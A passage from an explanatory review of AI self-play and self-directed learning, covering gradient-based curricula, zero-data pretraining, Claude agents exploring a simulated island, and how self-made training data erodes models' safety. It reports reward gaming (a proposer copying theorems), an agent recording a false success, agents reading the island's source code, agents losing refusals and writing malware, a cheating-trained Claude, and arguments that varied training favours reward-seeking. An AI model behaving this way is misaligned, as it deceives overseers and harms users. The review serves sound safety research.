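The results were much worse when only one difficult goal counted. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent trained with the progress-based method reached the game's dungeon in 2 percent of attempts and never placed a furnace or collected 64 pieces of wood. Practising only the target goal never worked. The researchers then had a language model judge, before training, which goals would help with which others. The agent collecting wood, for instance, practised with smaller amounts first. With this information,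 success rose to 44 percent for the dungeon, 79 percent for the furnace and 17 percent for the wood.

The comparison put the progress-based method at a disadvantage because only progress on the target goal counted. Even so, it shows that an agent may need to know what a skill leads to, as well as how fast the skill is improving. In this case, the knowledge of what a skill leads to came from a model trained on human text.

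### Estimating progress from one gradient

A proposer that invents new problems has no record of the solver's past progress on them. The most direct solution is to train a copy of the solver on each batch of problems and see whether it improves, but this takes a lot of computation. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that one such method, SOAR, took 109 hours of GPU time to complete 20 steps in a test. CompassPlay's own method completed 200 steps in 95 hours.

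CompassPlay saves time by using gradients. For each weight in a network, the gradient gives how much the error on an example would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. If the gradients for two examples point in similar directions, a small training step on one should also help with the other. CompassPlay rewards the proposer for the cosine of the angle between the gradient for its new problem and the average gradient for a set of reference problems. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

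The experiment used Absolute Zero's programming puzzles and a 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 solved maths problems as the reference. Only the proposer's reward differed:

| Proposer's reward | Coding average | Maths average |
|---|---|---|
| None (only the solver's training changes the shared model) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

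The difficulty reward did not help in maths, which fits the earlier evidence that it contributes little. The gain from alignment is less certain than it looks, because the maths scores varied between runs by about as much as they differed between the two rewards. The reference problems also gave the proposer indirect information about the kind of reasoning the maths tests would require.

In a second experiment, on theorems in Lean, the proposer learned to exploit this reward. The reference was now the solver's proof of a theorem that the proposer had just seen. The proposer learned to repeat that theorem, often changing only the names, because a proof aligns best with itself. By round 75, 96 percent of its eligible theorems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. The corrected method matched the difficulty reward's results with 40 percent less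 GPU time, though each method was run only once.

### Two models that start from nothing

CompassPlay still needs a capable model and a target. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) needed neither in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained two small networks from random weights, without any human text, images or problems. The generator writes programs, and the learner tries to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and any computer file is a sequence of bytes.

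The programs run on a universal machine, a very simple computer that could carry out any computation with enough time and memory, though both are limited in the experiments. The machine's language has eight basic instructions for things like adding 1 to a number, repeating a step or outputting a byte, and Cowsik and colleagues added ten shortcuts for common combinations. Every possible string of instructions runs without an error, so the generator doesn't first have to learn to write valid code. A program can also read random bytes, so its output may differ each time it runs.

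In each round, the generator writes new programs, the machine runs them, and the learner trains on the output. The system also reuses old programs and makes small random changes to successful ones. Then the generator trains to write more programs like those that earned a high reward.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding sequences that the learner found hard to predict. They rejected this because a program can make its output as hard to predict as possible by mixing in random bytes, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

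Instead, they rewarded programs that would continue what the learner had recently been learning. The reward for a program with output y in round e is

r = | ⟨ ∇L(y; θₑ), P ⊙ (θ_past − θₑ) ⟩ |

L is the learner's average prediction error on the sequence, and ∇L is the gradient of that error. θₑ is the learner's current set of weights, and θ_past is the set from halfway through the training so far (in round 1,000, the set from round 500). P is the training algorithm's current step size for each weight. The system multiplies each weight's gradient by its step size and by its change since the halfway point, then takes the absolute value of the sum.

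For example, suppose the learner has only two weights, both with a step size of 1, and that since the halfway point the first has changed by 3 and the second hasn't changed. A sequence with gradient (2, 0) earns 2 × 3 = 6. A sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient close to (0, 0) and earns almost nothing. Random bytes might have a large gradient such as (0, 5), but they earn nothing because training has made no lasting change to the second weight.

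This is closely related to learning progress. Without the step sizes and the absolute value, the formula is a first-order estimate of how much the learner's error on the sequence has fallen since the halfway point. With it, the system can estimate progress on a sequence the learner has never seen, without running the older version of the learner.

To test the reward, Cowsik and colleagues trained 1-million-parameter models with several alternatives to it and measured their error on real data, in bits per byte. Guessing evenly among all 256 byte values would score 8.

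| How the system chooses programs | Web text | C code | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with no generator | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 3.93 |
| Reward: measured fall in error after one training step | 7.40 | 6.37 | 7.59 | 3.67 |
| Reward: alignment with the last training step | 6.39 | 4.95 | 7.22 | 3.39 |
| Reward: alignment since halfway, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
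| Reward: alignment since halfway | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.27 |

Measuring progress directly worked badly, as expected when comparing across a single noisy step. Some runs with the two one-step rewards also failed outright, which worsened their averages. The table doesn't include a directly measured fall in error since the halfway point, so it can't show that gradients are better than direct measurement over the same period.

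The most informative comparison is with the shuffled version, which gives each program another program's reward so that the generator can't learn which programs are useful. It still achieved about three quarters of the full method's improvement over random programs on text, but little more than a third on images. As in Absolute Zero, the reward therefore matters less than the description of the method suggests, and much of the benefit must come from other parts of the system, perhaps the reuse and alteration of old programs.

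### Better predictions of data it has never seen

The main experiment asked whether more self-play improves predictions of real data when neither network has trained on any. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the results with

L(C) = E + A · C⁻ᵇ

where C is the amount of computation, E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and b sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. For web text b was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about 25 percent of the removable error. It was 0.116 for C code, 0.145 for images and 0.260 for audio. Published values for models trained directly on such data are broadly similar: 0.05 to 0.10 for text, and 0.17 for code. The fits can be sensitive to details, however, since storing the same images' bytes in a different order gave 0.066.

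Models with similar values of b can still differ in how well they predict. A model that has never seen English has a higher E, and no amount of self-play would remove that part of its error.

Programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter ones more likely, led to much slower improvement. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had already shown that training on the output of random computations can help with real data, but its data did not adapt to the learner. Within 512 rounds, Cowsik and colleagues' generator found programs that produce Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these among 164 million random programs, only arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7.

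Models trained on hand-designed data still predicted text and code better than the self-play models. That data consisted of strings from random grammars, which resemble the nested structure of language. The self-play models did better on images, music and speech.

The learner also picked up some general abilities. After seeing enough examples in its input, it could reverse a string or look up a value in a list almost perfectly, without further training. When later trained on real audio, a model that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. But its advantage in accuracy had shrunk considerably by then, and the comparison doesn't count the training done during self-play.

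All these models have fewer than 25 million parameters and read at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so it is unknown whether the improvement would continue at the size of a useful language model. "Zero data" is accurate for the training itself, since no real data changed the networks' weights, but real data did influence the experiment indirectly. Cowsik and colleagues used prediction errors on web text and human DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they picked the reward formula after trying several at small scale.

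The method cannot teach a model facts about the world. Some programs print the correct boiling point of ethanol and others print wrong ones, but the reward doesn't favour the correct one. Cowsik and colleagues therefore present self-play as a complement to natural data. It may teach general patterns such as copying and nesting, but the model has to learn facts from data about the world.

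## Language-model agents left in a world without a task

Cowsik and colleagues' networks started with random weights and no prior information about the world, whereas a commercial language model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing about games, tools and physics. Some researchers have therefore dropped the reward formula and let such a model choose what to do next.

Voyager (2023) prompted a language model to propose its own goals in the building game *Minecraft* and write programs to achieve them. It saved working programs in a library and retrieved them later for similar goals. OMNI, from about the same time, uses a language model to pick tasks that are interesting as well as learnable. This relies on the assumption that the model has absorbed what people find interesting from their writing. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection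 Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, point out that nobody had validated this assumption by directly comparing the goals that models and people choose.

Both systems explicitly ask the model for a task. A group at MIT left out that request.

### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a small simulated island. They ran 13 agents, each alone for 30 hours. The island had raised platforms, a tall column named the Spire, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a text list of every object's position, size and colour, without images, and acted through six commands, such as jump, place and throw. Each session opened with the single word "Begin". Whenever the model stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

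Every hour, the program cleared the conversation and restored the island to its original state. Each agent kept only a folder of files, including a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques. Since the model's weights never changed, the only data the agents made for themselves was what they wrote down. The resets also kept the agents active, because in longer sessions they had tended to fall into idle loops after a few hours. In early runs, some agents had read the island's source code, so the researchers blocked access to it.

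Eight of the 13 agents reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. The Spire is too tall to jump onto, so they built steps from cubes or the rock. Agents also bowled the rock at cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and spelled their names on the ground. Almost all the agents discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, a feature the designers had added to see whether anyone would find it. The agents got the idea of basketball from human writing, but they had to work out how to play it with these objects.

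With no verifier, the agents also had to judge their own success. One agent's program reported 50 consecutive cycles of juggling two cubes in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that its program was grabbing each cube again just after releasing it. It cancelled the record, added a delay and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. By then it had recorded an earlier false success in its memory and built a monument to it.

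### The throw that nobody had planned

One agent made the most striking discovery after a prediction failed. It had thrown a cube straight up from the ground and measured a peak height of 19.55 units. When it threw a cube during a jump, it expected about 26 units but measured 32.24. It guessed that the cube had inherited some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while the agent was falling should peak lower than one thrown from the ground, even though it starts higher. The agent tried this, and the cube reached only 16.27 units.

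The island's code confirms the explanation. It sets the velocity of a thrown object to

v = s·d + 6·u + 0.35·v_body

where s is the requested speed, d the direction of the throw, u a unit vector pointing up, and v_body the agent's own velocity. The researchers had not asked for the last term. OpenAI's programming tool Codex added it when it wrote the code from their general description of the world. Six of the 13 agents discovered the effect and tested it.

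The agents therefore learned something about the island that its designers didn't know, though it is ordinary physics that a thrown object keeps its thrower's motion. They got some of the details wrong. One agent wrote in its notes that a cube fully inherits the agent's velocity, but in the code it inherits only 35 percent. An agent also attributed the ring's long flights to aerodynamics, which the island doesn't simulate.

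### When the activities narrowed

At least two runs became repetitive. Agent 9 climbed the Spire in hour 2 and discovered the mid-jump throw in hour 13, but it spent hours 15 to 30 mostly laying patterns on the ground. Using the same few objects, it made a different pattern each hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. After finishing a spiral galaxy in hour 17, it announced that it was resting and answered each prompt to continue with a single full stop. Cloos and colleagues do not measure how many other runs became repetitive.

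Agent 12 spent most of its 30 hours arranging cubes into figures. At the start of each session, it read a list of its earlier figures and chose one that wasn't there, such as a butterfly or a sailboat. In effect, it followed a novelty rule based on names. It never ran out of new names, but making a sailboat taught it little more about the island than making a butterfly had.

A false note probably helped to keep agent 12 on the ground. The agent had measured that a jump lifted its body by about 0.02 metres, marked this as "verified", and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. The other 12 agents all recorded a way to jump onto platforms. Agent 12 never reached one, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the note. An agent that always turns left at the first corridor limits its own data in the same way, though agent 12 did so because of a note it had written.

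### What the notes were worth

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 fresh agents whose memory files were blank.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
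| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 cubes | Similar overall, and every agent beat 4 cubes |

The island has 12 cubes, enough for only two five-cube towers, so an agent has to make more cubes with the rock to build a third. If the notes had no effect, a gap as large as 8 versus 2 would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

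The notes were clearly useful, but the comparison doesn't show that play was a good way to spend 30 hours, because the fresh agents had spent no time on the island. A fairer test would include agents that spent 30 hours practising assigned tasks or following an instruction to work out the island's rules. They might have learned more than the agents that played, or they might not have discovered the mid-jump throw.

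To find out which notes mattered, the researchers erased every mention of one belief from an agent's memory. They ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task, and repeated the procedure with two other agents:

- **Making cubes with the rock.** Without this technique, agent 2 built an average of two towers instead of six. Its scores on the other tasks did not change.
- **A false belief about stacking.** Agent 7's notes claimed that placing cubes was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. Deleting this claim made its tallest tower significantly taller.
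- **The mid-jump throw.** Without it, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a cube on the Spire. But it also put more objects there, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

Each pair of versions differed only in the deleted text, so the comparisons are strong evidence that particular notes caused particular successes and failures. The third result shows that a true and useful note can make an agent worse at a related task. However, the researchers chose these three agents and beliefs, so the results don't measure what share of all the notes was useful.

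### Did the agents play because of their instructions?

The agents had no task, but each had a personality file, SOUL.md, that described it as a "naturally curious" agent that became bored easily and loved exploring. Digital Trends left this out when it reported that the agents had no instructions on what to do next.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Claude agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description wasn't necessary for varied behaviour. But these agents still received the original memory templates, which asked them to record hypotheses and the evidence that would confirm or refute them. That request may have encouraged the experiments, though it can't explain the basketball. The researchers report the four later tests only for the main group, so it is unknown whether agents without the description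 would have learned as much.

Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full instructions but did far fewer kinds of things, so the description wasn't sufficient either. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded making a ground pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or editing their files. A language model that searched the transcripts for playful episodes found an average of 38 per Claude run, 22 per Kimi run and 15 per GPT-5.5 run. Each model ran in its own company's programming tool, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

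These results suggest that the behaviour depends more on the model than on being told to be curious, but they don't explain what in a model's training produces it. Cloos told Czech Television's ČT24, in *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, that the agents' play shares some basic causal mechanisms with human and animal play. The deletion experiments support the narrower claim that what the agents wrote while playing improved their later performance. They don't show that the agents chose their activities for the reasons a child or an animal would. The cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu, whose comments appear in UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, was impressed but didn't think the paper had established that the models were really playing.

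### Choosing which potion to learn

Models also differed widely in a simpler test of self-chosen goals. Molinaro and colleagues compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. The recipes never changed, and some potions were ingredients in others. Players received no extra payment or credit for learning the recipes, and didn't know that a test on all six would follow. Each model played 50 games as text.

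| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Correct while learning | Correct in the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17 percent, the score a player would get by knowing one potion out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept choosing the first potion on the list and failing to make it. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy during learning to 99 percent, but it then repeated its previous choice 98 percent of the time.

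This could be a problem for systems like OMNI, because a model that keeps choosing a task it has already mastered will produce little new data to learn from. Choosing differently from people isn't always a disadvantage, though. Gemini spread its choices less evenly than people did, yet it learned nearly every recipe, and for generating useful data, how much the learner learns matters more than how human its choices look.

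The potion game results don't show how these models would behave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also spent ten hours on the island, where it showed all the signs of play that Cloos and colleagues looked for, though less strongly than Opus 4.7. The island's instructions encouraged curiosity and its agents kept notes, either of which might explain why Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently there. Molinaro and colleagues did not test Opus 4.7, and they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort.

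### Sampling or investigating?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that today's language-model agents explore at random instead of investigating. Schmidhuber, who pioneered artificial curiosity, is a co-author. The argument starts from the fact that a trained model is a fixed function that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token. New observations change the function's input but not the function itself. Drawing more varied answers from the model, they argue, doesn't improve its understanding of the environment.

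They reserve the word "curious" for an agent that meets four conditions:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions that it expects to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context.

An open-ended curious agent must also choose for itself what to investigate. Voyager stored what it learned as programs, but no part of it scored predictions about *Minecraft*, so it couldn't choose actions by how much it expected to learn from them. Dai and colleagues' CDE doesn't meet the first condition, because its bonus measures how improbable the model's own answer is, not how the world responds.

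A fixed function can still learn if its input includes its history. For example, the rule for calculating a running average never changes, but its estimate improves with each new number. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that learning within the context might satisfy the first two conditions. They argue that it doesn't by itself satisfy the third or fourth, because nothing directs the agent towards informative actions and what it learns is lost when the context ends.

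The island agents are a harder case than Voyager. The agent that discovered the mid-jump throw was investigating, at least in that episode. It predicted that throwing while falling would give a low peak, and tried it because the result would test its explanation. It wrote down what it found, and after a reset it used the note to predict how high a throw from a raised platform would go. It expected about 54 units and measured 62.03. Its files carried the knowledge beyond the context, as the fourth condition requires.

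It is less clear that the agents generally chose actions to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one. That preference should disappear when researchers switch off the agent's curiosity signal. Nobody has run this test on the island, where the agents have no separate signal to switch off. Cloos and colleagues selected the throwing episode as an illustration, so it may not be typical, and agent 12's hourly drawings probably taught it little about the island. By Amayuelas and colleagues' standard, curiosity in a system whose inner workings are hidden should be considered not yet demonstrated, rather than absent.

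### Building a curiosity signal from context

One could try to supply the missing signal by measuring how much each observation improves a model's later predictions. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, tested this idea. A frozen sequence model predicts what will happen next from the history in its context, and a separate policy trains to collect observations that help it. One of their rewards for an observation is

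r = Σ [log p(later result | full history) − log p(later result | history without this observation)]

where the sum runs over all later results. If an observation raises the probability of each of two later results from 1/4 to 1/2, it earns 2 bits. The system can thus estimate learning progress without retraining a world model after every step.

But the reward can be misleading. Suppose an agent already knows a building perfectly, but a faulty lift takes it to a random floor. Seeing which floor it has reached helps it predict what it will see next, so the observation earns a reward even though it reveals nothing new about how the building works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in worlds where results are partly random and depend on the current state, no formula based on a finite number of the model's predictions can always match the true information gain on average.

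The problem disappears if each result depends only on the chosen action and the world's hidden rules, as in a series of separate experiments. Their reward then approaches the true information gain as later observations accumulate. They tested this reward in three settings of this kind, including the code-breaking game *Mastermind*. A noisy version of the game randomly replaced one colour in the player's guesses before scoring. A policy rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing in this version, while policies rewarded for improved predictions still performed well.

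The island is probably in the harder class. The height of a throw depends on how the agent is moving when it lets go, and the same requested delay between jumping and throwing gave heights of 32.24 and 30.19 units on two occasions. A biased reward might still guide exploration there, but it would need a model with accurate probabilities. Elmoznino and colleagues used models trained for each environment, and they caution that large general-purpose models are often poorly calibrated.

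## What training on self-made data does to a model's safety behaviour

What an agent learns from its own activity can change whether it will help someone do harm. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a computer virus, but a model gets no practice in refusing from the puzzles it sets itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of self-improving agent and found that each became less safe.

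### Before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues first tested four of the published Absolute Zero models, which had trained on programming puzzles they generated themselves. The four were a general model and a Coder model at each of two sizes, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the researchers compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They gave the models several sets of harmful requests, including the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark, and used another language model to judge whether each answer was safe. They also tested the Coder models on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software.

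All four models were less safe after self-training. The general 7B model ended with 59.5 percent safe answers. A later repair raised this to 62.75 percent, still below the model's original level.

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training themselves on the two 7B models for 200 steps, repeating HarmBench every 10 steps to see how the loss of safety develops. The smoothed curves fell over the course of training, which suggests that safety eroded gradually rather than because of one bad batch of puzzles.

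Two other systems showed the same decline. AgentGen invents simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains a model on solutions to them. After this training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct behaved safely in fewer of the 2,000 cases in Agent-SafetyBench. SEAgent operates a computer through its screen, and a separate tutor model sets it harder tasks as it improves. On 140 tasks from a safety benchmark for such agents, it attempted unsafe actions more often after training in most risk categories. The trained agent carried out harmful instructions that the original had refused and clicked on phishing websites that the original had avoided.

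### Losses without any training

A coding agent called SE-Agent became less safe although its weights never changed. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model than the others, and worked through 50 real software issues three times, writing down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then put these strategies in the model's context and gave it the RedCode-Gen requests. It refused 87 of the 160 requests (54.4 percent), down from 159 (99.4 percent) without the strategies. The share of requests for which it produced successful malicious code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

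This drop is too large to be chance, but it is unclear what about the agent's strategies caused it, because the experiment only compared a prompt that included them with one that didn't. Perhaps any long passage about solving coding problems makes a request for malware look like routine work. Testing prompts with advice from a human programmer, or with equally long notes on another subject, would show whether it matters that the agent wrote the strategies itself.

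A second memory experiment used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, a model received a record of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. In one case, the model had evidently learned that reassurance gets good ratings, so it told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 percent of cases, and never did so without the records. But the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how often models would accumulate such misleading experience.

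Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build up its own record over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with success. The cause is fairly clear from the logs, but the size of the change is uncertain because the researchers tested the agent on only ten requests at a time.

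Agents can also save their mistakes in the tools they write. In 25 tests, a model first did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive, and could save the program it wrote as a tool. It then received a similar job with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 percent of the second jobs ended unsafely. In some cases the tool was faulty, and in others the model used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

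### Is self-made data the cause?

These experiments establish that safety declined in particular systems. They are much weaker evidence that the decline happened because the data was self-made.

The Absolute Zero models are a poor test because they started from base models, which haven't been through the training that turns a model into a safe assistant. A base model can seem safe because it is bad at answering. If it responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with repetitive nonsense, a judge will probably call the answer safe. Training it to answer clearly would then lower its safety score, even if its willingness to help hadn't changed. This can't explain all the results, since AgentGen and the coding agent with notes both started from models trained to follow instructions, and RedCode-Gen counted only clear refusals as refusals.

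Ordinary training can also weaken refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng and colleagues, 2024), which Shao and colleagues cite, found this effect even with harmless data that people had prepared. Refusals also fell in one of Shao and colleagues' own experiments, which involved no self-made problems. They used a program to find the best sequence of steps for a model to follow on HumanEval, a set of programming problems written by people. This sequence generated three solutions and picked one. It cut refusals on RedCode-Gen from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, partly because the last step favoured detailed answers, and a working piece of malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

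To isolate the effect of self-made data, researchers could make three copies of a chat model that has had thorough safety training. The first would invent problems and solve them. The second would solve human-written problems of the same kind and difficulty, with the same algorithm, reward and number of steps. The third would solve the first copy's problems without inventing any, because learning to write hard problems might itself change a model. If refusals fell equally in all three, the source of the problems would not matter. Wei and colleagues have already trained a pair of models much like the first two, to compare their skill at repairing software. Testing both on the RedCode-Gen requests would be an easy first step.

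*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers evidence about training on human-written data. It used GRPO to train a model on GSM8K, an existing collection of school maths problems, and tracked 15 patterns of activity inside the network. Whether a pattern increased or decreased was associated with whether it had accompanied right or wrong answers at the start, although the reward did not refer to any of the patterns.

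Suppose, for example, that 20 of a model's 100 answers have some habit, and that 70 percent of those are right, compared with 50 percent of the rest. There are then 14 right answers with the habit and 40 without it. A model that learns to imitate its right answers will show the habit in 14 of 54 cases, or 26 percent, up from 20. Habits that earn less reward become rarer in the same way. Declining to answer never earns a reward on a maths problem or a programming puzzle, so training could make a model decline less often, whether people or the model wrote the problems. This is a conjecture, because the experiment tracked internal patterns and not refusals.

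However, a model can keep refusing harmful requests even after a great deal of bad training. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model cheated and hacked on graded tasks. But in ordinary conversations it still refused to help with a terrorist plot, and it did no worse than the normal model on tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It stopped refusing only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

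The contrast with Absolute Zero may arise because the models had different amounts of safety training to lose. It also exposes a weakness in how Shao and colleagues measured safety. A benchmark of plain chat requests could miss bad behaviour that appears only on tasks that look like graded exercises, which are the only tasks a self-play system does.

### One alarming passage

The best-known warning sign from self-play is a few lines of text that Llama-3.1-8B produced during its Absolute Zero run. While planning a puzzle, the model wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and cited it as a reason to study the safety of such training.

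Much of the sentence restates the proposer's task. The proposer earned the most reward for puzzles that the solver could barely solve, so it was trained to outsmart another machine. The remark about less intelligent humans goes beyond that task, but it may come from the many boastful machines in the fiction the model was trained on. The passage doesn't show that the model had a lasting aim, or that self-play changed what it would write. Testing for either would require counting such remarks in thousands of transcripts from before and after self-play, and from a matching run on human-written problems, then checking whether the remarks occur alongside harmful actions.

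A single run is also a small sample. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small Qwen model to score its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and repeated the training 60 times. Every run started with the same model and used the same questions in the same order, but half worded the request for a score differently. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be conscious, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. Zhong describes this as a toy project, and a self-awarded score is far less constrained than one based on checking a puzzle answer in Python. Still, looking at only one of the 60 runs would have given a very misleading picture of what the method does.

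### Data that nobody has read

Developers who fine-tune a model on a fixed dataset can inspect the data first, remove harmful examples and add examples of refusals. Shao and colleagues argue that self-improving agents largely take this control away, because the data doesn't exist until training is under way. There can also be too much data for people to review. Reading the 6.3 million outputs of Bailey and colleagues' theorem prover at ten seconds each would take one person 17,500 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work. The automatic filters in these systems check whether a problem is valid, but seldom whether it is good for the model's character.

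Reviewing every self-made problem might not have prevented the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues report that safety fell even when the self-made data contained nothing explicitly harmful. If that is right, the damage comes from the combined effect of many exercises that each look harmless, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have approved them all. Deleting bad problems is therefore less promising than measuring the model as it changes or adding something to its training that the exercises lack. Developers can do both of these because they run the training loop, even though they don't write the problems.

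### Attempts at repair

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for most of the failures they found. None of those in the table restored the original level of safety:

| System and remedy | Measure | Originally | After self-improvement | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, general 7B: a short round of safety training afterwards | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
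| Coding agent with notes: an instruction to treat them as references only | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Models with records of past ratings: a similar instruction | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Optimised sequence of steps: an instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The extra safety training produced the smallest gain, 3.25 points, which is 13 more safe answers out of 400 if the test was HarmBench. The training was light, so a stronger version might work better. The instruction to the coding agent recovered only 12.5 of the 45 points the agent had lost, but adding it takes almost no effort.

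Instructions worked better against malicious code from outside. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of popular software projects and asked Qwen3-235B to turn the projects into tools. It refused only 7.28 percent of the time, but 69 percent of the time when told to assess each project's safety first. For faulty tools that an agent writes itself, they propose scanning each tool automatically before saving it and checking it again before each reuse, but they didn't test either measure.

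Developers could also add safety examples during self-training instead of repairing the model at the end. OpenAI researchers tried something similar in the company's regular reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...*. They mixed in a small share of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and concern for people's wellbeing. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and later harmful fine-tuning eroded the traits less than it otherwise would have. This is encouraging for self-play, where later training can also erode good behaviour. But the experiment tested the traits against harmful data, and puzzles that reward only correct answers may affect a model differently.

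Shao and colleagues also recommend testing every self-made change for safety before it takes effect, and keeping earlier versions to return to. Such a check would probably have caught the customer-service agent's sudden change at round 60. The slow decline in the Absolute Zero runs is harder to catch, because each update may look acceptable next to the one before. Developers would have to compare each new version with the original model and decide in advance how much decline in safety to tolerate.

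### Could varied practice favour reward-seeking?

Loss of refusals is fairly easy to measure. A subtler possibility is reward-seeking, in which a model learns to work out what its grader rewards and to produce that, whatever the task was meant to achieve. This can look like excellent performance during training, then lead to bad behaviour where the grader is absent or easy to fool.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to identify the training pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address them. Researchers could also use these measurements to test arguments about reward-seeking that have so far been mostly qualitative.

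One of these arguments is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, develops it with a toy model. In each environment, a model can succeed through a skill specific to that environment or by reasoning about the grader. Suppose practice in one environment brings a tenth of its benefit to each of the others. With 101 environments, a habit that transfers this way grows 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as fast as it would in one environment alone, while a skill that doesn't transfer grows no faster. Given enough environments, reward-seeking can therefore outcompete the specific skills even if it is very rare at first, as long as reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as those skills. The essay calls some of the toy model's simplifications unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task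 in one way never helps with the other. If specific skills helped a model that reasons about the grader, but reasoning about the grader didn't improve those skills, reward-seeking would outcompete them more easily.

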